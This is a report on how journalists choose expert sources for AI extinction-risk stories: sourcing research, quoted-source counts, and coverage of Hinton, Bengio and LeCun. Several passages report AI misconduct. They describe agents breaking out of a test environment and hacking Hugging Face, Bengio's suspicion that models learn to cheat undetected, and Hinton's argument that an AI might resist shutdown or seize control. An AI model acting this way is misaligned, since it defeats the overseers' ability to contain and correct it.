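# Who gets quoted in AI risk stories: expert sourcing and false balance

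## How does a reporter decide whom to quote about AI risk?

Since 2023 news organisations have regularly reported the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Reporters cannot check this claim by observation, and few have the training to check technical arguments about future machines. Their stories therefore consist mostly of what sources say, and how dangerous AI seems to a reader depends a good deal on whom the reporter called.

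An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and of how to tell whether they do. The two subjects only partly overlap. Much alignment work concerns the ordinary misbehaviour of today's models, and a perfectly obedient system could still pose an existential risk if someone used it as a weapon. A reporter looking for "an AI expert" may therefore find someone who knows a great deal about one subject but not much about the other.

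### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Many news stories about extinction risk from AI go back to one of two short public statements. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published one of them, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared in 22 words that reducing the danger of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) with John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jon Allsop and Mike Laws wrote that the statement was short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

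*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the most prominent: the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; three winners of the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize); people who wrote standard textbooks; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign.

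The other statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, came from another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, on 22 October 2025. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the idea. The institute's own account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Computer scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Steve Bannon, Richard Branson and the actor Stephen Fry. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence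 Ban* (2025) is a fair example of how editors handled such a list. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

The 2023 signatories ranked a danger without proposing a policy, whereas the 2025 signatories proposed one. Extinction appears only in a note above the 2025 text, at the end of a list of worries that begins with people becoming economically obsolete. Someone could sign either text without accepting the other, so a reporter who uses the 2025 signature list to count people who expect extinction has misread it.

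### What a source does in a story

Most obviously, sources give a reporter new facts. They also add authority, since a claim about machine intelligence carries more weight from a professor than from a reporter, and they provide conflict when they disagree. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) cites a 2013 study of news in nine countries in which government and expert sources together made up 60 to 70 per cent of all sources. Experts alone made up 26 per cent of sources online, 19 per cent in print and 10 per cent on television.

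Reporters quote experts for their knowledge of a subject, witnesses for what they lived through, and interested parties because they have a stake in the matter or speak for someone who does. The Danish School of Media and Journalism requires its students to sort every source this way before an interview. *Between the sharp angle and the scientific limitations* (Asmussen, 2025) includes the form they fill in, which has separate entries for formal competence (the standing to speak for an organisation), actual competence (knowledge of the subject), the source's leanings, and any personal or financial dependence.

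Sources on AI risk are hard to classify with this form. The Center for AI Safety sorted the signatories of its statement under two headings, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic under the first and Sam Altman of OpenAI under the second, though all three run companies that build the technology. A student filling in the form for Hassabis would have to write both "expert" and "party". The press release attributed the warning to "Top AI Scientists", while the New York Times headline attributed it to "Industry Leaders". Readers will probably trust the two labels differently, though neither is false.

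Reporters use the word "expert" loosely on other subjects too. Asmussen cites an analysis of Danish daily newspapers by two of her colleagues, who found that nearly half of the quoted experts were private analysts or representatives of organizations such as banks, think tanks and interest groups.

### From the deadline to the quotation

Most research on how reporters choose sources covers newsrooms in general rather than the AI beat, and some of it is decades old. Still, the pressures are probably much the same for a reporter who receives a 22-word warning of extinction in the morning and has to file a story by evening.

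A reporter's first consideration is the deadline. The sociologist Herbert Gans watched journalists at work at CBS, NBC, Newsweek and Time in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Deciding What's News* (1979), he concluded that they chose sources above all for efficiency, to get the most suitable news from the fewest people as quickly and cheaply as possible. Hurried reporters also use material that arrives ready to use. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) connects time pressure with reliance on public-relations material, and with stories that repeat its claims. The 2025 campaigners' launch text included quotations from more than a dozen people, which reporters could use without interviewing anyone.

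If the reporter does call an expert, the choice depends a lot on their contact list. Jon Kåre Time describes a reporter working alone on a Sunday who has to write an article on new dietary guidelines and will most likely ring a familiar name. Asmussen had such a list as a reporter in Copenhagen. In 2012 she needed a quick story on European integration, so she rang Marlene Wind, a researcher who always picked up and explained things clearly. Asmussen had already chosen her angle and wanted Wind to say something obvious to support it. Wind asked why she should spend her time stating what Asmussen could easily have read herself.

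Whom a reporter quotes also depends on who is available. The Open Notebook's *Planning interviews with scientist sources* (2025), a guide for science reporters, advises that an extra hour or two can make the difference between getting an interview and not getting one. A reporter who cannot spare that time ends up with whoever is free, and the people who are free are not a random sample. As Gans pointed out, news organisations do not pay their sources, so they tend to attract people whom somebody else pays to be sources. Asmussen likewise says of vaccines that if the researcher does not pick up the phone, a self-described expert with an agenda will.

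Being well known helps a source get quoted, up to a point. Journalists return to people who have given them usable material, and the editors Gans studied took an appearance in the New York Times as reassurance that a story was worth having. But editors also tire of familiar sources. In 1975 Newsweek's top editors hung up a map of an imaginary island and "banished" over-quoted sources to it, normally for a year. One science reporter in The Open Notebook's *How to Find Scientist Sources and Plan Interviews* (2021) avoids experts who have already been quoted several times and looks for people who have done relevant work but received little press attention. Reporters can break the habit of quoting the same people, but doing so takes time.

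Reporters value plain speech at least as much as rank. The television interviewers in Gans's study asked people questions off camera until they gave a concise answer. When Luise Anter (2021) interviewed sixteen print journalists, she found that a scientist's position often mattered less to them than how well the scientist suited the medium and the story. The journalists also said they often called scientists because they lacked the knowledge themselves, and did not consistently use them to back a view they already held. But this is a small group describing its own behavior, and Asmussen's call to Wind shows that reporters do sometimes look for a scientist to support an existing view.

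Finally, reporters have to satisfy their editors. Gans found that journalists could more easily persuade an editor to run a story, and defend it if it later proved controversial, when it came from someone in an official position. A reporter with two equally good quotations about extinction, one from a Turing Award winner and one from an unknown engineer, knows that the Turing Award winner's will cause less trouble.

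### Quotation as protection

The sociologist Gaye Tuchman (1972), in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, studied why reporters worry so much about that kind of trouble. At the newspaper she observed, reporters guessed at what the local editor wanted, the local editor guessed at what the editors above wanted, and so on up to the owner. A mistake could bring a reprimand or a libel suit. Tuchman's abstract calls objectivity a "strategic ritual protecting newspapermen from the risks of their trade", and quoting people is one of the ritual's main procedures.

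In her example, a US senator claims the Soviet Union is ahead in developing a certain missile. The reporter cannot verify this before the paper goes to press, and perhaps never will. But it is a fact that the senator said it, so the reporter can print that. To avoid being accused of favouring the senator, the reporter then asks the secretary of defense, who says the claim is false. The reporter cannot verify the denial either. By printing both statements, the reporter can claim to have given two sides and let readers judge, although readers are even less able to judge than the reporter was.

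A reporter can handle a claim about extinction in much the same way as the claim about the missile. The reporter cannot establish that AI may kill everyone, but can establish that Hinton thinks so. A New York Times headline in May 2023 put "Risk of Extinction" in quotation marks and attributed the warning to "Industry Leaders", two devices Tuchman had described half a century earlier. The obvious next step is to call someone who thinks the fear is nonsense. Pairing the two views could mislead readers about the state of expert opinion, a problem known as false balance, which researchers have studied most closely in climate coverage.

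Reporters can also use quotes to express their own opinions. Tuchman watched one reporter question a priest after a meeting with a federal attorney until the priest called the attorney's conduct rude. The reporter later explained that he had wanted the priest to say it so that he wouldn't have to say it himself.

Quoting a named source isn't dishonest, and it lets readers see where a claim came from. But attribution shows only who made the claim, and a newsroom that treats this as sufficient has little reason to find out whether that person was in a position to know.

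### Who sets the terms

Reporters also choose whom to quote partly to protect themselves. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), a study of how British newspapers covered mugging, Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that deadlines send reporters to institutions that produce news on a schedule. The duty to be impartial sends them to "accredited" people, whose position makes a statement safe to print, such as members of parliament on politics, or employers and union leaders on industry. Hall and colleagues count experts as accredited too, because experts supposedly pursue knowledge disinterestedly.

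They call these people the "primary definers" of a topic. Primary definers say first what the problem is, and anyone who disagrees has to start from their version. Once people in Britain were discussing race relations as a "problem of numbers", even liberals who showed that the immigration figures were exaggerated were conceding that the argument was about numbers.

The 2023 statement fits this pattern fairly well. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, replied that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. She was talking about harm that AI already does, but she entered the story as a critic of the extinction warning, so her point came across as a response to it. The announcement of the *Statement on AI Extinction* suggests that the organisers understood what was at stake, since they hoped to move the risk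 further into the "overton window", the range of ideas people can respectably discuss.

Primary definers can lose that status, however. *Trial by Media* (2011) describes how hostile newspapers came to define Ian Blair, head of London's Metropolitan Police, as "gaffe-prone" until his statements no longer carried the authority of his office.

In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, the political scientist Lance Bennett (1990) proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in the news to the range of views in mainstream government debate. In his account, journalists quote outside critics when officials are already saying something similar, and drop them when officials stop saying it.

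He tested this on New York Times coverage of US funding for the contras, the rebel army fighting Nicaragua's government. Two coders read the newspaper's index summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986, and recorded who gave an opinion on the policy and whether they supported or opposed it. Of 889 opinions in news reports, 604 came from US government officials and bodies, and 139 from domestic sources outside government. That proportion alone proves little, because the story was largely a fight between the president and Congress. The change over time is better evidence. In 1986 opposition in the House of Representatives collapsed, and critics outside government then almost disappeared from the Times, although polls showed a strong majority against the policy.

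This evidence comes from one newspaper's coverage of one foreign-policy dispute, and Bennett expected the range of views to be narrower in foreign affairs than in, say, civil liberties. Applying the idea to AI takes a further step, because the elites whose disagreements a technology reporter follows include company heads and famous scientists as well as legislators. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concludes from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage. If reporters index their coverage to these elites, they would quote more critics during a quarrel between Meta's leaders and the executives who signed in 2023, and fewer after a truce, even if researchers at large had not changed their minds.

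## Who is quoted in AI news, and how often?

Counting the sources quoted in AI news can partly show whether elites set the range of views in the coverage. Researchers have done this for British, American, Canadian, Swedish and Spanish news. Nearly all of them studied AI news in general, where stories about gadgets, investments and jobs far outnumber those about extinction. Several also finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

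ChatGPT's release greatly changed news coverage of AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after the launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders became more central to the discussion, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. Counts from before the launch are therefore out of date, although they are still the most detailed evidence on some points.

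### Counts from before ChatGPT

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the unique sources and academia 17 per cent. The Reuters Institute's press release for the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, gives the 33 per cent figure as a share of articles, but the researchers later gave it as a share of sources. According to the release, most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior executives, industry sources outnumbered government ones six to one, and 12 per cent of articles mentioned Elon Musk.

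The subject matter probably explains much of this. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, and a reporter covering a product launch will naturally ring the company. A warning about extinction is a different kind of story, so the 33 per cent figure may not apply to it.

A year later, in the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen and three colleagues looked at which academics get into the news. They used Google Scholar profiles to find the 150 most cited AI scholars with academic email addresses in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They then searched 34 British and 80 American outlets for each name together with AI keywords, from September 1980 to September 2019. The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9 per cent of all mentions in the UK and 70 per cent in the US. More than half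 the scholars in each country had no mentions.

Ryazanov and colleagues misreport this finding as the ten most *cited* scholars taking up 70 per cent of the media space. Those scholars got only 7.5 per cent of the mentions in the UK and 3.6 per cent in the US. Brennen's team found no statistical relationship between a scholar's citations and their mentions in the news. Reporters may still consider academic standing, since everyone on the list was already near the top of the field.

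Ties to companies mattered much more. The 49 scholars with an industry affiliation, about 16 per cent of the 300, had 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the citations. In a regression that also accounted for factors such as career length and gender, an industry affiliation was associated with 34.6 times as many mentions in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US, though the researchers warn that these estimates are very uncertain. Mentions per person, calculated from the published shares, were still about 8 times as high for scholars with an industry affiliation as for the others in the UK, and 11 times as high in the US.

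It is unclear whether scientists become prominent in the news because they work for technology companies. The companies' big press operations may put them there, but companies also hire scientists who are already famous. One British journalist told the researchers that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". Copying further concentrates coverage on a few scientists. A tabloid technology reporter admitted to rewriting quotations that other reporters had gathered, so a scientist may give one interview and appear in several papers.

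Canadian coverage also leaned on a few computer scientists. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), collected 7,244 articles that five Canadian publications ran between 2012 and 2021. They used named-entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people and organisations in a text, and interviewed 14 journalists. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) reported in their English summary, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, that the name of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's machine-learning methods, came up nearly 500 times in 344 articles, or roughly one article in twenty. One journalist asked them who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

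Dandurand and colleagues argue that such scientists speak for a network of universities, funding bodies and companies that needs AI to succeed, and that they use interviews to promote it. This was a reasonable reading of the decade they studied, but it was already going out of date when they published it in April 2023. Bengio had just signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, a change of mind that a count of quoted names would not show.

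The label "critic" has a similar problem. The critic mentioned most often in the Canadian articles was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, while no researcher who studies AI critically appeared more than 40 times. Hawking's best-known criticism was that AI could end the human race. So the Canadian figures are decent evidence that reporters neglected social scientists, but much weaker evidence that they neglected warnings of catastrophe.

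### Counts since ChatGPT

The highest figure for industry is for the New York Times. Barakat and her colleagues at the New Protagonist Network analysed a sample of the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry (Barakat 2024, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*). The other 33 per cent came from government, academia, civil society organisations (6 per cent) and elsewhere.

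Barakat also noticed that the Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". This is only one example, but it suggests that an academic can appear in a story and still carry less authority than the executive quoted above them.

The figures of 67 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2018 don't show that industry doubled its share. The 2024 figure comes from a single American newspaper and the 2018 figure from six British outlets. Barakat also counted people quoted, while the British researchers counted unique sources. Her article gives percentages without the number of stories or people behind them, so readers cannot judge how much chance could have affected the result.

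The newest count is from Spain. In *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?* ("Who can speak about artificial intelligence?"), Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026) examined 311 articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline, published in the digital editions of El País and El Mundo from January to June 2025. The articles had 529 people as sources. About 49 per cent were "professional" sources, a category of technology executives, consultants and others in the private sector. Academics and researchers made up 31 per cent and government 13 per cent. The academic share was considerably larger than in the British study, though again the categories differ.

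The two researchers also sorted the articles by their main angle. About 34 per cent presented AI as driving progress, and almost 30 per cent focused on threats and risks. The second group is closer to the AI risk stories this report examines, but it covers every kind of harm, and extinction may be only a small part of it.

A Swedish study comes closer still, although it covers opinion articles rather than news. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept 74, discarding those that mentioned AI only in passing. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Company and university authors co-wrote the other four.

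Three academics then divided up the texts and classified each as making no argument about risk, an argument about short-term risk, or an argument about long-term risk. Long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios or existential threats to humanity. The team had removed the authors' names and affiliations from the texts, which was sensible because readers may find existential risk in an article more readily if they know it was written by a physicist famous for warning about AI. Bruinsma and colleagues found that writers emphasized short-term risks more from 2022 onwards, and that academics led the debate while politicians were fairly quiet.

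The contrast with industry's lead in the news pages is probably real, but it doesn't mean Swedish reporters prefer academics. Authors submit opinion articles and editors accept or reject them, which suits people who have an argument to make and time to write it. News reporters respond to events, and companies produce many of them.

### The share of women

The Spanish count of 2025 found that women made up 26.84 per cent of sources, with almost no difference between the two newspapers. An earlier study, *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)*, found 23.59 per cent among 4,132 sources in 2,548 news items. The rise of about three percentage points could be chance, because the 2025 sample of 529 people has a margin of error of nearly four points. Differences in which outlets and articles the researchers chose could also explain it.

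Women's share of sources in AI coverage is similar to their share of people in the news generally. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández compare their result with the Global Media Monitoring Project, an international survey of who appears in the news. In its 2025 edition, women were about 29 per cent of the people in Spanish news on all subjects and about a quarter worldwide. Their share varies more between topics within AI coverage. Women were 40 per cent of the sources in articles on education, 37 per cent in those on health and 19 per cent in those strictly about technology. In articles on threats and risks they were 29.6 per cent, slightly above their average across AI coverage.

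English-language figures are lower. The consultancy AKAS, whose result appears on a Simon Fraser University page, used pronouns in a global database of online news to infer whether each person quoted was a man or a woman. Reporters in English-speaking countries quoted men 3.7 times as often as women in news about AI, apparently in 2023, which would make women about 21 per cent of the people quoted. Counting pronouns lets AKAS cover millions of articles, but it doesn't show whether the people quoted are experts.

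AKAS also found that in 2023 English-language media quoted five men eight times as often as all 42 women on Time magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI. The men were Musk, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman. Four of the five were running large technology companies, so reporters would have had to quote them about business whatever their expertise. The gap is therefore better evidence of who heads these companies than of how reporters choose between equally qualified scientists.

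The 2019 study of cited scholars allows a fairer comparison. Women made up 18 of the 300 scholars, or 6 per cent, and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions. Ryazanov and colleagues describe the 6 per cent as evidence of bias against female experts, but Brennen's team drew up the list from academic citations, so journalists didn't choose who was on it. Reporters mentioned the women about as often as their share of the list would predict. But the eight American women received 11.4 per cent of the US mentions, while the ten British women received 1.4 per cent of the UK ones. With groups this small, one or two well-known people can account for most of the difference.

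More women reporters might slightly raise the share of women quoted. In the Spanish newspapers, men signed nearly four times as many AI articles as women. The Persistent's *When An Expert Is Needed, Media Still Quotes Mostly Men* reports that, in the 2025 monitoring data, women were 29 per cent of the sources in stories by women and 24 per cent in stories by men. On these figures, even an all-female AI desk would still quote mostly men.

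### Mentions, quotations and benchmarks

Counting the people a story mentions can give a different result from counting those it quotes. Suppose a story about the 2023 statement on extinction names three chief executives who signed it, reproduces the statement, and quotes one university researcher who thinks the fear is silly. Three of the four people mentioned come from industry, but the only person quoted is the academic. The Canadian study and the 2019 study both counted names, so they measure who is prominent in AI news and only indirectly who gets to speak in it. Barakat counted both ways and found that industry made up 61 per cent of the people mentioned and 67 per cent of those quoted. The method made little difference in her sample, but it could make a large difference in stories built around a list of signatories.

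The imaginary story also shows that a person's employer is a poor guide to their opinion. The industry's own leaders were divided on extinction in 2023, although the usual complaint about industry sources is that they praise their products. If 60 per cent of the people quoted in extinction stories worked for technology companies, readers could not tell from that figure whether the stories leaned towards alarm or reassurance.

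Judging whether two thirds is too large a share for industry requires something to compare it with, and the right share depends on the story. Companies employ many of the people who know how the most capable models work, so a story on what a new model can do might reasonably draw most of its sources from them, but a story on whether governments should restrict those companies probably should not. The 2019 study is more informative than most because it compared mentions with a benchmark, academic citations. Citations are a debatable measure of who is worth hearing, but readers can see the comparison and argue with it.

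Studies of AI coverage often rely on the same few newspapers. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that the New York Times was the dominant source of data in six of the most comprehensive earlier studies. Their own sample, by contrast, leaves out sites that require a subscription. Very little of this work covers television or radio, where many people hear about AI risk.

### How to count sources in extinction stories

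None of these counts is limited to stories about extinction, and such a count may not exist. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández call studies of the sources in AI coverage of any kind scarce. Counting the sources in extinction stories would not be hard, however, and most of the parts needed to do it already exist.

The researchers would first choose outlets and dates, perhaps from May 2023 onwards, and search for "AI" near words such as "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence". Someone would then have to read the results, because a search for "existential threat" also finds articles about AI as a threat to publishers or to Hollywood. The Swedish team had to discard more than three quarters of its search results.

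Garcelán et al. (2025), in *Analyzing Womens Representation and Gender Bias in AI Media Coverage*, use a coding scheme with a separate block for sources, in which they record whether an article contains quoted statements and then the name and biographical details of each person. An extinction count could start from the same block and add a few things, with one row for every source in every story:

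- How the source appears: in direct quotation, in paraphrase, or only by name. The coder would also note the number of words and whether the quotation came from an interview, a press release or another outlet.
- Where the source worked on the day of publication, with room for more than one answer. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and was also an emeritus professor, so a single box for "industry or academia" would misdescribe him in one month or the next.
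- What the source does. The useful categories here are finer than "academic". They would separate people who run the companies building the most capable models from working safety researchers, whose daily job is to align, test or monitor AI systems, and both from researchers who study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. Some critics argue that reporters leave this last group out.
- The capacity in which the reporter uses the source: as an expert, an interested party or a witness.
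- What the source says about extinction: that it is a serious possibility, that the fear is unfounded, or something else. The third answer needs to be a real option, because plenty of researchers are unsure.
- Where the source comes in the story, since the first person quoted has the best chance of defining the problem.

Coders should judge each source's position without seeing the source's name, as in Sweden. At least two people should also code some of the same stories independently, to check whether they interpret the categories the same way. In the Spanish study, two researchers did this for 30 articles and reached 0.87 on Holsti's coefficient, which is the number of decisions they agreed on divided by the number each made. This test is fairly lenient because coders will agree on some decisions by chance. They would probably agree less often on what a source thinks about extinction than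 on whether the source is a man or a woman.

The sample would also have to be large. If working safety researchers made up 3 per cent of the sources in a count the size of the Spanish one, there would be about 16 of them, and their true share could easily be as low as 1.5 per cent or as high as 4.5 per cent. Comparing their treatment across newspapers or years would take several thousand sources.

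With the table complete, the researchers could compare the positions in the stories with the spread of opinion among AI researchers, or the people quoted with those who publish on the subject. The results might well differ, because a newspaper could accurately reflect the balance of opinion in the field while quoting hardly anyone who studies the risk.

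## Why are the "godfathers of AI" the usual experts in extinction stories?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun would probably be among the most quoted sources in extinction stories if someone counted. Journalists call these three computer scientists the "godfathers of AI". They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI boom. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. These networks learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections until their answers improve.

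### How the label reached the headlines

The nickname is older than the warnings. In a Daily Telegraph profile quoted by the University of Toronto, Hinton said he was "slightly embarrassed by being called the godfather". He was then working for Google and advising the new Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. The article covered the city's boom in AI start-ups, and Hinton was cheerful about it. He argued that people need not fear automation, because everybody could benefit from higher productivity in a sensibly organised society.

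In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began telling interviewers that AI might threaten the human species. That November the New Yorker ran a 10,000-word profile of him by Joshua Rothman, titled "Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built". His own university, the University of Toronto, also used the nickname, calling its interview with him "The Godfather in Conversation".

In October 2024 Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The University of Toronto's *In his words* attributes the prize to his work on neural networks, including Boltzmann machines, an early type that borrowed from statistical physics. Fortune (2026) reports that he put the odds of a "theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" winning the physics prize at perhaps one in two million. Since then people have tended to mention the prize and the "godfather" nickname together. When he appeared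 before a Canadian Senate committee in February 2026, the chair introduced him as a Nobel laureate and added that "we'll call him the 'Godfather of AI'", according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026).

September 2026 was the busiest month so far for the "godfathers of AI" label, or close to it. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. The BBC asked Hinton about that figure. On 16 September he addressed a private briefing for US senators, and he told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act.

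Three headlines from that month were "Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence", "Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI" and "'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end". None of them includes Hinton's name. Editors apparently expect readers to know who the godfather is, or think the title matters more than who holds it. Bengio usually gets a milder label, such as "AI pioneer", which AFP and CBS News both used.

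### What each of them believes, and where he works

Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. His main commercial tie was to Google, which bought his three-person start-up for $44 million in 2013 and employed him for the next ten years. He takes the risk of extinction seriously but does not claim to know how likely it is. When the BBC asked whether the chance was above 10 per cent within a decade, he said 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (The News International, 2026) includes both remarks.

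Hinton gave his reasons in an interview with the Atlantic on 24 September, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said an AI with a goal will work out smaller goals that help it get there. Asked to reduce carbon dioxide, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people. A much smarter one would realise that nobody wanted that, but it might still protect itself from being switched off, or take control from humans because that is an efficient way to get things done. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, but he does not want to halt development. He compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

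Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe, trustworthy advanced AI. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio told AFP in Montreal that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those for nuclear arms. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) carried the same interview, so it reached readers in both Seoul and Luxembourg.

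His more technical claims got less prominent coverage. In a blog post of 11 September, Bengio wrote that current systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm. He also suspected that AI companies' attempts to fix misbehaviour may in effect select for systems that cheat without getting caught. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported his November complaint that companies were using humanity as a guinea pig without independent oversight. On 24 November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* quoted him again. Most of these statements concern loss of control, which could end in extinction, but a reporter who writes that Bengio predicts extinction overstates his claim.

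LeCun thinks the fear is unfounded, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He used to be Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as building "world models" for industry. These are systems meant to predict what will happen next in their surroundings.

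LeCun gave a fuller argument in Seoul on 12 October, as 박 (2026) reported for the Korean site iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction because today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, so he does not think a superhuman AI will suddenly appear. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

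Two of the three now run organisations whose prospects depend partly on who is right. Governments have less reason to pay for LawZero if the danger is imaginary. AMI Labs stands to gain if customers decide that the language models sold by OpenAI and Anthropic are limited and that those companies worry too much. Both men held these views before they founded their organisations, so they probably don't hold them for the money, but readers should still know about their financial interest.

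### Why the three men suit a news story

Quoting a Nobel laureate can reassure a nervous editor more than quoting most other scientists can. A reporter can also cite the prize instead of judging the science. Rothman prepared for his New Yorker profile by reading a deep learning textbook and taking an online course in linear algebra, but a reporter who has to file by evening doesn't have time for either.

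Rothman told Scanlan, in an interview for Nieman Storyboard, that he chose Hinton because AI was too big a subject for any single article, but writing about Hinton "would get you into the ballpark". The idea was more attractive because Hinton had recently begun warning about AI. Choosing a subject this way is sensible for a profile. It works less well for a news story about extinction, because describing Hinton's life doesn't explain what the evidence shows.

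Hinton's life also gives journalists a story that readers can follow without knowing anything about neural networks, that of an inventor who regrets his invention. Fortune (2024) compared him to Prometheus and called him "a walking paradox", a man whose discovery brought him acclaim and then became a source of constant worry. It is less clear how much he regrets his work. He sounds more worried than remorseful, since he still expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and doesn't want people to stop developing it.

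Finally, the three men disagree. Forlini's article opens with their shared prize and then points out that LeCun is the only one of them who is not deeply concerned. This is convenient for a reporter who needs one expert to warn of the risk and another to dismiss it. Both sides have the same award, so it is hard to accuse the reporter of matching a great scientist against someone without scientific standing.

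Reporting on this quarrel can hide where the two sides agree. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a supposedly secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed containment. Hinton, discussing the same incident, said that such systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them. The two more or less agree on this point, but they disagree about whether better engineering will still be enough when the systems are much smarter, and a story could usefully explore that. Forlini's headline instead featured LeCun calling Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

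### Does the inventor know whether it is dangerous?

In August 2026, SlashGear ran a story headlined "Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast' If It Gets Smarter Than Humans" (Oliveto, 2026). In it, Oliveto assures readers that Hinton "knows a thing or two about this tech". The reasoning seems to be that Hinton invented AI, that an inventor understands his invention, and that someone who understands a machine can tell whether it is dangerous. Each claim is partly true, but each is weaker than the one before it.

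Hinton did make fundamental contributions. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he listed several, including the idea of representing a word as a pattern of activity across many units. He also helped introduce backpropagation, which traces a network's error backwards to work out how each connection should change. But Fortune was wrong to say in 2024 that he won the Nobel for "discovering neural networks". As he told the Canadian senators, the approach goes back to the 1950s.

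The godfathers are also not the only people who could claim to have invented today's chatbots. In *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 董 called Aidan Gomez, Hinton and Bengio "AI godfathers". Gomez runs the AI company Cohere and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The article presented him as another pioneer issuing a warning, and he did call the models extremely powerful cyberweapons. But he blamed the summer's breakouts on weak security around the models rather than any drive towards autonomy, a view fairly close to LeCun's.

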